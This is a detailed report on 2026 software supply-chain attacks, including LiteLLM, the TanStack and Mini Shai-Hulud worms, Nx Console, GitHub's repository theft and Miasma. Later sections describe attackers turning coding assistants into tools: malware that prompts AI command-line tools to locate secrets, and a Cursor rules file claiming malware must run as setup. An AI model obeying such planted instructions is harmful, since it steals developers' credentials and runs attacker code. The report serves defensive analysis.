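The best-documented harm was to BerriAI. Between 12:58 and 13:01 UTC, the attacker used Dholakia's account to make 70 private repositories public, which Boost Security confirmed from GitHub's public activity records. Some repositories contained the setup of customers' production systems, and one contained a private key for creating software licences. The attacker also defaced 15 company repositories and replaced the introductory pages of 182 of Dholakia's personal repositories.

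Mercor, a LiteLLM user that recruits specialists to help train AI models, confirmed a security breach linked to the compromise. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen the company's data, but Mercor's confirmation does not verify the group's account of what it took. Public messages from TeamPCP and its associates deserve the same caution, since extortionists benefit from exaggerating their thefts.

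On March 27, three days after the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP published malicious versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 of telnyx, a PyPI library for adding phone calls and messages to software. PyPI also traces this attack to a token exposed through Trivy. The releases remained available for 3 hours 42 minutes, until reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. Datadog advises assuming that all credentials were stolen from every machine that installed the affected versions of either package.

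Both projects then adopted trusted publishing. LiteLLM also separated its tests, security scans and publishing into different environments, so a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. It released version 1.83.0, the first from the new system, on March 30.

### The second LiteLLM compromise, October 2026

Those changes closed the route the attackers had used in March. On October 21, another attacker, whom LiteLLM has not named, used the new release system to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

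*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key for an internal agent platform in a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

LiteLLM had built the platform so that AI agents could propose changes to its code. The platform held a GitHub token for this purpose. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, rather than to a limited account made for the agents, and gave full control of every repository.

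The attacker used the leaked key to enter the platform on October 10 and took the token. Next, the attacker ran build workflows that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. The system's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway, though doing so might have attracted attention.

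LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Trusted publishing and the signature offered no protection because the attacker controlled the approved workflow. The attack also reached LiteLLM's Docker images, which had been safe in March.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the release with LiteLLM's public code and found an extra build setting that appeared in no public commit. The release's installable files also included harmful code that was not in the repository. Comparing each release with its source could have detected this even though the signature was valid.

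As in March, the harmful code ran whenever Python started. One startup file launched a credential stealer that also looked for model keys in LiteLLM's database. Another started a backdoor that reran the stealer every hour and fetched new code from the attacker. LiteLLM noticed the release after about 80 minutes. PyPI's copy was frozen 1 hour 43 minutes after publication, but the Docker images remained available for almost an hour longer because staff had to wake the people who could remove them.

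The technique appeared again in November 2026, when malicious releases of two agent frameworks on PyPI also ran at every Python start.

### axios and OpenAI's app-signing workflow

A week after the first LiteLLM attack, a different group compromised axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send web requests. The attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published versions with an added dependency, whose install script put a remote-control program on the user's machine. Unlike with LiteLLM, installing the package was enough to start the attack.

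One of the affected systems was a build workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps. Macs check an app's signature to confirm which company made it, so someone who stole OpenAI's signing certificate could try to pass off a harmful program as a genuine OpenAI app. This made the workflow a more valuable target than an ordinary test job.

OpenAI said in April that the workflow had run a malicious version of axios and had access to the certificate. The company concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order of the job's steps. It replaced the certificate anyway and asked Mac users to update their apps. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software. OpenAI attributed its exposure to a workflow that used a movable reference and had no release delay.

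In August, Amazon attributed the axios attack to a North Korean group. The attack was therefore separate from TeamPCP's campaign, although the timing was similar and both groups were interested in build workflows.

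## A self-spreading worm with valid signatures: from TanStack to GitHub, May 2026

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. These versions had valid signatures because they came from TanStack's own release workflow. They contained a worm that used stolen credentials to add itself to other people's packages.

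The worm reached a machine belonging to a contributor to Nx Console, a popular extension for code editors. A week later, an attacker used that contributor's identity to publish a malicious version of the extension. A GitHub employee's computer installed it, and the attacker copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

### How a package worm spreads

A package worm starts with one malicious release. When somebody installs it, its code searches the machine for publishing credentials. If it finds any, it queries the registry for the packages that the credentials' owner maintains, adds itself to each one and publishes new versions. Other people's tools install those versions, often automatically, and the process repeats on their machines.

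In the LiteLLM attack, a person had to choose the next target and upload the files. A worm does both in minutes, and its author does not need to know in advance whose machines it will reach. To spread to more packages, it needs the publishing credentials on build machines and package maintainers' laptops. Most machines hold no such credentials, but the worm can still steal their cloud keys and passwords.

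The 2026 attacks were modeled on Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025. According to Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, it automatically compromised and redistributed packages. Its successor was called Mini Shai-Hulud. Socket, cited in heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, dates that campaign from April 29, 2026, and suspects TeamPCP, the group behind the first LiteLLM attack. Packages related to the software company SAP were among those compromised earlier. The wave of May 11 was much larger, with more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI*.

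### An outsider's files in TanStack's release workflow

TanStack used a `pull_request_target` workflow to build contributors' code and check how much each proposed change would increase the size of its packages. Whoever wrote the workflow knew this was risky and put the build in a separate job with read-only permissions.

TanStack's *Postmortem* describes two gaps in that separation. The read-only setting did not stop the job from saving files to the project's cache, because GitHub's caching step uses a different credential. The release workflow loaded files from the same cache.

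The attacker copied the repository on May 10 and renamed the copy to keep it out of searches for forks. They gave the harmful commit the invented author name "claude", in imitation of Anthropic's model. On the morning of May 11, the attacker opened a pull request, purportedly to simplify part of the build. TanStack's ordinary tests could not run until a maintainer approved them, as GitHub requires for first-time contributors, but `pull_request_target` workflows run without that approval.

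The size check ran the attacker's code and, at 11:29 UTC, saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache under the name that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all changes from the pull request and closed it, but the cache remained.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered cache and ran the attacker's programs during the build. TanStack used trusted publishing, so it had no stored token to steal, but the workflow had permission to request a short-lived one. The attacker's code read that token from the build machine's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm at 19:20. A second merge had started another run, which uploaded a second set at 19:26. Together, the two runs published 84 versions, two for each package.

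These weaknesses were already known. Adnan Khan had described cache poisoning in 2024, and the Cline project had exposed its publishing tokens through a shared cache a few months before the TanStack attack. The attacker had copied the memory-reading script from a March 2025 attack on a widely used GitHub action, including the comment that credited its author. TanStack acknowledges that it had never audited its `pull_request_target` workflows, although the danger was well known.

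TanStack also had some luck. The attacker's files broke the project's tests, so both runs failed and the normal publishing step never started. TanStack had no alerts of its own for unexpected releases, but outside researchers raised the alarm about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack believes a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Removing the packages took longer. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, which was true of nearly all of these. TanStack could only deprecate them and ask npm's security team to delete the files, and people could still install the packages in the meantime.

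Installing any of the malicious versions ran the worm. TanStack's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), explains that each one listed an extra, optional dependency at an address inside TanStack's own repository. The dependency's code was in the attacker's fork, but GitHub makes commits from forks available under the original project's address. After the code ran, the dependency's installation failed by design, so npm discarded it and left no trace in the project's folder of installed packages.

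TanStack cleared its caches that evening, rewrote the size check and pinned the outside actions it used. It later discussed closing its repositories to pull requests from strangers. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that the maintainers disagreed most about this idea, because many maintainers start by contributing a small change.

### What the valid attestations proved

The malicious versions had genuine provenance attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow. In *Postmortem*, the account published by the company that makes Nx Console, Hsu writes that users could not distinguish these versions from legitimate releases.

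An attestation proves where a package was built but does not prove that the build was clean. Here it could not show that the workflow had loaded files from a stranger's pull request, or that the attacker's code had uploaded the package instead of TanStack's publishing step. Anyone who looked up the two workflow runs would have found that both had failed, but installers do not check that.

TanStack concludes that trusted publishing lacks a review of each release, and proposes either adding manual review or detecting releases that come from an unexpected step.

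The attackers also exploited the way registries display these checks. On May 19, they used a maintainer's compromised account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, many of them from @antv, a family of charting tools. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites Endor Labs' finding that 42 of the malicious packages displayed forged verification badges on npm's website. A tool that checks the signature itself can detect a forged badge, but it will accept a genuine attestation from a hijacked workflow.

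### From TanStack to Nx Console

Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and editors derived from it, such as Cursor, had about 2.2 million installations. At 20:43 UTC on May 11, one of its contributors installed the dependencies of an unrelated project, including a malicious TanStack package published 77 minutes earlier.

The project had a defence against this, a setting for pnpm (an alternative to npm's own installer) to reject any package version less than seven days old. But the project had also pinned pnpm itself to version 10.14, which ignored the setting without a warning because pnpm only introduced the release delay in version 10.16. Hsu recommends that teams automatically check whether their installer is recent enough to enforce the delay.

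The worm found a token that GitHub's command-line tool had made available on the contributor's machine. Nx had a practice of keeping such tokens in a password manager but did not check whether everyone followed it. Within a minute of the installation command, the attacker had used the token to add a workflow designed to collect the Nx organisation's secrets, under a name that imitated a trusted bot. The attacker then deleted the records of workflow runs in several repositories.

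TanStack published its advisory a few hours later. Nx found nothing wrong in its own repositories and did not realise that a contributor's laptop had been compromised. The attacker returned on May 15 with different software, which Hsu thinks could mean that somebody had sold the token or that a second person was using it. The last recorded use of the token was just after midnight on May 16, a little over four days after the theft.

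On May 18, an attacker published Nx Console 18.95.0 under the contributor's identity. Nx required a second person to approve releases of its main products, but not of this extension. Hsu lists four factors behind the attack: the TanStack compromise, the ignored release delay, the accessible token and the missing approval. Removing any one of them would have prevented it.

VS Code normally updates extensions in the background, and the malicious code ran when the editor activated the extension, so people who already had Nx Console could be infected without installing or approving anything. The code searched for cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and the contents of any unlocked 1Password account, and it installed a backdoor. The extension's page still displayed a verified-publisher badge, which confirmed who owned the account but not who was using it.

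### How long the extension was available and who received it

Reports give different figures for how long the malicious extension was online, depending on the starting point and which store they cover. The extension was available in Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace and in Open VSX, an independent store that also serves editors derived from VS Code.

| Measured from | Visual Studio Marketplace | Open VSX |
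|---|---|---|
| Publication | 17 to 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Nx's first alert, at 12:36 UTC | 11 minutes | 33 minutes |

The first row is the better measure of exposure. The alert was an email that Microsoft sends after every upload, and a maintainer who was not expecting a release happened to read it immediately. Open VSX sends no such email, and the maintainer thought to check there only after removing the other copy.

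The number of people affected is less certain. Microsoft initially reported 28 installations, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx recorded about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. On May 20, Nx updated its advisory to warn that the impact might be much greater than Microsoft had reported.

One user can produce several activations by reopening the editor, but 69 installed copies would each have had to start almost 90 times to produce 6,000. A likelier explanation, which Hsu raises but could not confirm, is that Microsoft's count omits automatic updates. The number of affected users is probably well above 69 and below 6,000. Nx advises everyone who had automatic updates on during the 39 minutes between the first upload and the last removal to assume the attacker has their credentials.

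### The theft from GitHub

One of the affected computers belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub says in its *Investigation update* (2026) that it detected the compromise on May 18, isolated the machine and began replacing its most important secrets the same day. GitHub's statement mentions only a "poisoned VS Code extension", which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies as Nx Console 18.95.0. Hartman reports that the extension reached the employee's machine through an automatic update.

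The figure of 3,800 stolen repositories came from the attacker. GitHub called it "directionally consistent" with its own findings, and the Canadian agency repeats it as fact. The repositories contained GitHub's own source code and internal settings. GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached its customers' repositories, though some internal ones included customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations.

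On May 26, GitHub also replaced the key it uses to sign updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. GitHub called this a precaution, as OpenAI had when it replaced its certificate after the axios attack, and said all existing files were genuine. Customers had to install the new public key to receive further updates.

The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the malicious extension to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Corgea (2026). The entry could mislead readers who think of a vulnerability as a coding mistake, because the attacker needed no flaw in VS Code or the extension. The editor installed an update from an approved publisher, as designed.

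Hartman also lists OpenAI, Mistral and Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, as victims of Nx Console. That cannot be right for Mistral, because its packages were compromised a week before the malicious extension existed. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) also traces the company's breach to TanStack rather than Nx Console, and reports that the intruder did not get beyond the company's GitHub environment.

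### Mistral's and Microsoft's Python packages

The worm reached Mistral, a French developer of AI models, within hours of the TanStack attack. Mistral publishes packages that let programs use its models. Malicious versions of three of these packages appeared on npm late on May 11, and a malicious version of its Python package, mistralai 2.4.6, appeared on PyPI shortly after midnight UTC. The npm and PyPI versions were each available for roughly three hours.

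The npm versions were harmless in practice because they tried to run a file that the attacker had failed to include. The Python version worked, and started a hidden process to collect credentials when a program on Linux imported the package. Mistral (2026) attributes the releases to an automated worm and an affected developer's device, and says its infrastructure was not compromised. It closed the investigation on May 14.

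Mistral normally released its Python package through trusted publishing. According to its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), version 2.4.6 had no matching tag, commit or workflow run. As with Cline, the attacker had found another way to upload. Checking the package's origin would have helped here, because the release did not come from the usual workflow.

On May 19, an attacker uploaded to PyPI three malicious versions of durabletask, Microsoft's Python package for running long, multi-step jobs. The package has more than 400,000 downloads a month and is a general programming tool that AI developers can also use. As in the Mistral release, the malicious code ran when the package was imported, and only on Linux, which suggests that the attacker was targeting servers and build machines more than laptops.

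Wiz's *durabletask* connects the attack to the @antv wave earlier that day. A GitHub account compromised in that wave became active in the durabletask repository at 15:08 UTC, in a pattern that matched earlier thefts of workflow secrets. The repository's secrets included a PyPI publishing token, and the first malicious version appeared at 16:19. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* concludes that the repository was not breached, because it contains no commit or tag for the malicious versions. But their absence shows only that the attacker did not build the releases there, so a token could still have been stolen.

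Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, reports that Microsoft confirmed the compromise and had withdrawn the affected versions by 18:04. Many reports mention 35 minutes, which is the time between the first and last uploads. The first version may have been available for up to an hour and 45 minutes.

Microsoft had not set up trusted publishing for durabletask, so PyPI accepted the stolen token from the attacker's own machine. Because no earlier release had an attestation either, users could not treat a missing one as a warning.

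The durabletask malware could spread without publishing any packages. It used stolen cloud credentials to run itself on up to five other machines in the same Amazon account, and did the same with applications in a Kubernetes cluster. If a system's settings suggested that it was in Israel or Iran, the malware had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file. The maintainers later released a clean version, 1.5.0, but the same contributor's account was involved in another attack on Microsoft's repositories in June.

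### The August worm and three registries

Around May 22, someone published what appeared to be the worm's complete source code on GitHub, with a note inviting others to insert their own keys and servers. Copies were soon in use, so finding similar code in an attack became weaker evidence that TeamPCP was responsible. Other npm worms also appeared. *Catch-Up Bulletin, June 23 to August 28, 2026* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes one that spread on August 4 from a compromised maintainer's account through the data-storage library keyv and related packages.

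On August 28, a version of Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in openapi-react-query-codegen, an independent package that generates code for use with one of TanStack's libraries. The project's release workflow published a test version whenever a particular two-word comment appeared on a pull request, without checking who wrote it. The workflow ran the contributor's code with permission to request an npm publishing credential. A stranger opened a pull request, posted the comment and soon controlled the package's releases.

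In about 20 minutes, the attacker published ten versions, eight of which contained the worm. The first batch hid a command in the instructions for compiling the package instead of using an ordinary install script. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), the command ran even for users who had turned install scripts off, though npm version 12 blocks it by default. The attacker began publishing the second batch, which added an install script, less than a minute after the first public warning.

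These releases also had valid attestations. Kennedy (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen*, found that the worm could use a compromised workflow's identity to obtain genuine signatures for the packages it infected next. A project that installed an infected dependency could therefore pass on the worm with a valid attestation, even if its own workflow had no unsafe trigger.

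Earlier versions of the worm could republish packages on npm and on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Kennedy found new code for PyPI that tested stolen tokens and kept the ones that worked. An infected JavaScript package could therefore lead to malicious Python and Ruby packages if a developer worked in all three languages.

There is no public evidence that it did so in August. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud* counted one affected package, and SafeDep found no suspicious releases among the publisher's other npm packages. The maintainer removed the unsafe trigger that evening, and the malicious versions were gone from npm about three hours after the first appeared.

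The worm also made recovery more dangerous by installing a program that regularly checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and could delete the user's files if it did not. Benamou (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*, therefore advises victims to disconnect the machine and remove that program before revoking the token. The @antv wave in May had contained the same mechanism.

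Police in Australia arrested suspected TeamPCP members about a day before the August attack. Benamou considers whether somebody still had access from the group's earlier operations or somebody else was using its code. The worm contained new encryption keys, and its source code had been public for three months, so the code does not show which explanation is correct.

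## Malware that runs through coding assistants, 2025 and 2026

Coding assistants are useful to attackers because they can already read a developer's files and run commands. In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction for Amazon's coding assistant, Q, into an official release of Q's extension. A month later, malware in the Nx build packages prompted the AI tools on victims' computers to look for secrets. In June 2026, a worm called Miasma reached a Microsoft repository and left settings files that could start the worm when a developer opened the project. On October 29, 2026, the marketplace for the code editor Cursor distributed a fake copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours.

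### How extensions update themselves

Many developers use an assistant through an extension to a code editor such as VS Code. The editor normally installs new versions of the extension from a marketplace automatically, and the new code usually runs with the developer's access to files and commands.

Automatic updates to editor extensions deliver security fixes quickly, but developers have less control over them than over package updates, because extensions are installed in the editor and a project's lockfile does not cover them. An attacker can reach existing users by publishing a malicious version under the extension's name, as happened with Nx Console, or by altering the copy the marketplace distributes.

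Moving to a new editor can also install an extension that the developer did not choose. In *Flawed extension scanning*, an unconfirmed report on Cursor's forum, a user says this happened when Cursor transferred their extensions from VS Code. Somebody had claimed one extension's name on Open VSX, which supplies Cursor's marketplace, and Cursor installed the malicious extension with that name.

### An instruction hidden in Amazon Q's extension

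Amazon Q Developer's VS Code extension is open source, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, builds it automatically. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the build settings contained a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's repository, and the release process included that code in version 1.84.0.

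The added code ran when the editor started the extension. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code was designed to call Q's command-line tool, a version of the assistant that developers use from a terminal. The attacker therefore only had to write a request for the assistant to do the damage, rather than a program that did it directly.

The attack failed because a syntax error in the code prevented the call to Q from succeeding. AWS found that the code had not changed any of its services or its customers' systems.

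AWS first described the incident as an attempted modification that had not affected any users. Two days later, it acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0 without the code. It asked customers to remove every copy of the old version, including any software derived from it, because those copies still contained the malicious code, even though it could not run.

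### Nx: malware that asked AI tools to search

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects. On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of the main nx package and several of its plugins on npm. The Nx maintainers' advisory, which Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx* reproduces, lists eight affected versions of the main package. According to Upwind's *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, the exposure lasted just over five hours.

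The attacker got in through an unsafe build workflow. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* cites the maintainers' finding that an outsider could inject commands into the workflow. The workflow ran with a token that could change the repository, according to The Hacker News (2025). Snyk found that on August 24 the attacker altered another part of the build system to send the project's npm publishing token to the attacker's server. Two days later, the attacker used the token to upload the malicious packages directly to npm. Upwind mentions only a leaked token, but a record from Google's open-source security team in GCVE (2025) also traces the theft to the workflow.

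An install script started the malware as soon as one of the packages was installed. The malware checked whether the machine had the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If it found one, it prompted the assistant to search the machine and list the locations of files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then collected secrets and uploaded them.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this with an older technique called living off the land, in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own. Coding assistants read many files in normal use, so security software may not treat this as suspicious.

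A written request can also be harder for security tools to recognise than code. Malware that searches for wallets and keys usually contains code to do so, which scanners look for. Semgrep's *Security Alert* notes that the Nx attacker replaced much of that code with a prompt. Scanners can be updated to recognise a particular prompt, but an attacker can easily reword it.

Upwind calls this the first known case of attackers using AI command-line tools to find and steal data, while Snyk calls it one of the first. A month earlier, the code in Amazon Q's extension was also meant to misuse an assistant, but it never worked.

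According to Socket, the malware also stole GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and wallet files. It could therefore steal credentials even from machines without any AI tools.

The theft exposed victims to more than one attacker. The malware used each victim's GitHub account to create a public repository with "s1ngularity-repository" in its name, where it put the stolen data in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can decode without a key. OSV's advisory *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) told users to search their account records for a repository with that name.

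The Hacker News also quotes the maintainers' warning that the malware added a shutdown command to two files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. The terminal would ask for the user's password and shut down the computer if the user entered it.

Some victims had not chosen to update Nx. According to kfchou's *s1ngularity*, many infections came through Nx Console, the editor extension that a different attack compromised nine months later. To check the version of Nx, the extension downloaded and ran the newest release. During those five hours, opening the editor could run the malware, even if the project used an older, safe version of Nx. The maintainers changed this behavior in Nx Console 18.66.0.

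### Miasma: settings files that run code

After the source code of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm became public in May 2026, somebody adapted it into a variant called Miasma. On June 1, security companies reported that Miasma had infected 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* notes that the variant added code to steal credentials for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* reports that it could also use stolen tokens to add itself to any GitHub repository the victim could change. It could therefore spread without a package registry.

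On June 5, an attacker added five files to the repository of Microsoft's durabletask, whose PyPI package had been compromised in May. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026), a report for StepSecurity, found that the attacker used the same contributor's account as in the May compromise. The attacker described the commit as a change to the program's code, although it changed no existing code, and falsely dated it to March 2020. The attacker also used the commit message to stop GitHub from starting any build workflows, since these might have raised an alarm.

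One of the five files contained the malware, and the other four contained settings for coding tools. A project can store such settings in its repository so that everyone on the team has the same setup. Some settings name a command for the tool to run, for example to install dependencies or start a test server. When a developer opens the project, the tool reads the settings and runs the command with the developer's permissions. All four settings files pointed to the malware.

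| Tool | What the planted file did |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ran the malware when a session started |
| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | Ran the malware when a session started |
| VS Code | Ran the malware as an automatic task when the folder opened |
| Cursor | Told the AI model that running the malware was a required setup step |

For the first three files, the tool itself ran the command, without any decision by an AI model. The Cursor file was a prompt injection in the project's rules for the model, which serve the same purpose as the AGENTS.md files many projects write for agents. It could work only if the model followed the instruction and was able to run the command.

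Kurmi compares the session-start setting to an install script for the developer's editor. Blocking real install scripts would not have helped, because the attack did not involve installing a package. Downloading the repository was safe unless the developer opened it in one of these tools.

Before running a project's commands, most of the tools prompt the developer to confirm that they trust the project. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes this as a one-time prompt that people click through without reading. A developer who had trusted durabletask months earlier might therefore receive the new files in a routine update without seeing the prompt again.

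SafeDep studied the same technique in mantine-datatable, an open-source component for displaying tables, and counted 121 affected repositories across the campaign. Some contained similar files for npm, Composer (PHP's package manager) and Bundler (Ruby's) that could start the malware when a developer installed dependencies or ran tests.

The malware file in mantine-datatable was 4.3 megabytes, more than ten times the size limit for indexing in GitHub's code search. A search would therefore find only the short settings files that started the malware. SafeDep says almost nobody reviews settings files, although changing one can be as dangerous as changing the program.

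### Why GitHub disabled 73 repositories

At 16:00:50 UTC on June 5, GitHub began disabling repositories belonging to Microsoft, its parent company, and 105 seconds later it had disabled 73. OpenSourceMalware counts 49 in the Azure organisation, 13 in Azure-Samples, 10 in microsoft and one in MicrosoftDocs. It concludes from the speed that an automated system disabled them.

The first explanations were unclear. GitHub cited a violation of its terms of service in its notice on the disabled pages, which The Hacker News (2026) reproduces. A Microsoft employee told customers the cause was an "internal management issue". On June 8, Microsoft said it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", according to Ars Technica's *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer*.

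Kurmi documents only one malicious commit, in the durabletask repository, but Ars Technica reports that dozens of Microsoft packages had been compromised and treats all 73 on GitHub's list as malicious. Because the list includes unrelated projects, such as the documentation for Windows drivers, OpenSourceMalware believes GitHub chose the others by their owner instead of checking each for infection. GitHub may have included them as a precaution.

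OpenSourceMalware also considered the link to Miasma circumstantial. Kurmi's findings make the link much stronger for durabletask, because the files planted there closely match those SafeDep found in mantine-datatable.

According to Kurmi, GitHub acted hours after the malicious commit, and developers who opened the project in between could have run the malware. GitHub then took 105 seconds to disable the repositories. Toulas (2026), in *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*, writes that the incident was contained within that time, but the figure leaves out the hours before GitHub acted.

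The shutdown also disrupted projects unrelated to durabletask. One of the disabled repositories held a GitHub Action that many companies' workflows use to deploy software to Azure, so those workflows failed. Pinning the action to an exact commit would not have kept them running, because the whole repository was unavailable. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that Microsoft later said the repositories had been restored after review.

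The attacker probably still had access from the May attack. According to Expert Insights, the software company Cloudsmith believes Microsoft had not replaced all the exposed credentials. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) states this as fact. The attacker used the same account in both attacks, which supports Cloudsmith's view but does not show which credential the attacker used. Microsoft knew about the Miasma worm, because its security researchers had published an analysis of it on June 2.

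### The false Claude Code extension

Cursor distributes Open VSX extensions to its users from a cache. On October 29, 2026, an attacker replaced copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache with malicious ones. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, says the malicious extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time.

Cursor says at most 5,000 users received it. The figure is based on requests for the altered files, so it should include automatic updates, and some of those users may never have run the code.

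The malicious code tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. It added the attacker's SSH key to the computer's list of accepted keys, then tried to turn on the remote-login service and connect to the attacker's server. Background scripts were meant to retry the connection about once a minute, even if the user removed the extension.

On most machines, the attacker could not have logged in. Turning on the remote-login service requires administrator rights, which the extension normally did not have, and the code also contained errors. The extension still added the key, installed the background scripts and sent the attacker information about the computer, including the username, Git email address, public internet address and working folders.

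It also collected the names, but not the values, of environment variables, which programs often use to store passwords and keys. Cursor still advised affected users to replace every credential on the machine, because an attacker who did get in could have taken more. Cursor also worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, which stopped the scripts from connecting.

The first notice named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* added version 2.1.312. Anyone who had checked only for 2.1.313 could have missed an infection. Cursor's check was more dependable because it searched for the attacker's key.

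Cursor has since traced the attack to Fireworks AI, a company it used to train and run models. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a store of shared data, and Fireworks exposed the key. The attacker used it to copy records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Cursor was allowed to use these sessions for training, but it had failed to remove all the passwords and keys from them.

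With credentials from those records, the attacker got into several online services that Cursor's staff used. The services contained old source code, customer support messages and more credentials, some of which customers had sent to the support team. One credential from Cursor's internal systems let the attacker write to the marketplace cache.

According to Cursor's account, it discovered the intrusion before the attack on the marketplace. If that order is correct, the attacker still had a working credential while Cursor was replacing the exposed ones, much as the attackers did at Aqua Security and Cline.

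According to Cursor, Anthropic did not publish the fake extension, and the attacker did not exploit a flaw in Claude Code. Open VSX never held the malicious version, so a user who checked the extension's page there would have found nothing wrong. Cursor says its own app and updates were unaffected. It rebuilt the marketplace and moved its models off Fireworks. It last saw activity by the attacker on November 1 and blocked it.

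### Features that work as designed and faults that makers can fix

Several products involved in these attacks worked as their makers intended. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code ran commands from a project's settings, and editors installed new versions of extensions. On machines infected through Nx, the AI tools accepted requests from another program running under the developer's account. Ars Technica quotes Cloudsmith making the same point about Miasma, which exploited no software flaw in GitHub or npm.

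Makers can still change such features, as npm did with install scripts in version 12. A coding tool could ask for permission again whenever a new command appears in a project's settings, and an editor could let organisations delay extension updates.

Other weaknesses were mistakes that the companies and projects could fix without removing a useful feature. AWS gave a build token too many permissions, and Nx let outsiders inject commands into a workflow. Fireworks exposed a key. Cursor left credentials in stored sessions, and its editor accepted altered files from the cache even though the originals on Open VSX were clean.

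Makers of coding assistants sometimes disagree about what counts as a fault. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that its assistants could run some commands, including file searches, without the user's approval. Prompt injection in a malicious file could trigger these commands if the user had a chat session open.

In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reported that Amazon Q's editor plugins could automatically run commands from a malicious project's settings, but only after the user had agreed to trust the project. AWS treated this as a security flaw and fixed it in version 1.65.0 of the underlying software, although several other coding tools run commands from a trusted project's settings as a normal feature.

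## Skills, instruction files and package pages written to mislead agents

The settings files that Miasma planted in Microsoft's repository could start a program as soon as a developer opened the project. Attackers can also plant ordinary text and rely on an AI model to act on it, as one did with an issue title at Cline. In 2026, attackers put such text in agent skills, npm package documentation and an AGENTS.md instruction file.

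### Why text can do the work of code

The main file in an agent skill is SKILL.md, which explains in ordinary language when to use the skill and which commands to run. The skill may also list dependencies. When a user asks for something the skill covers, the agent loads SKILL.md, fills in the details of the request and runs the resulting command. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that this command runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges.

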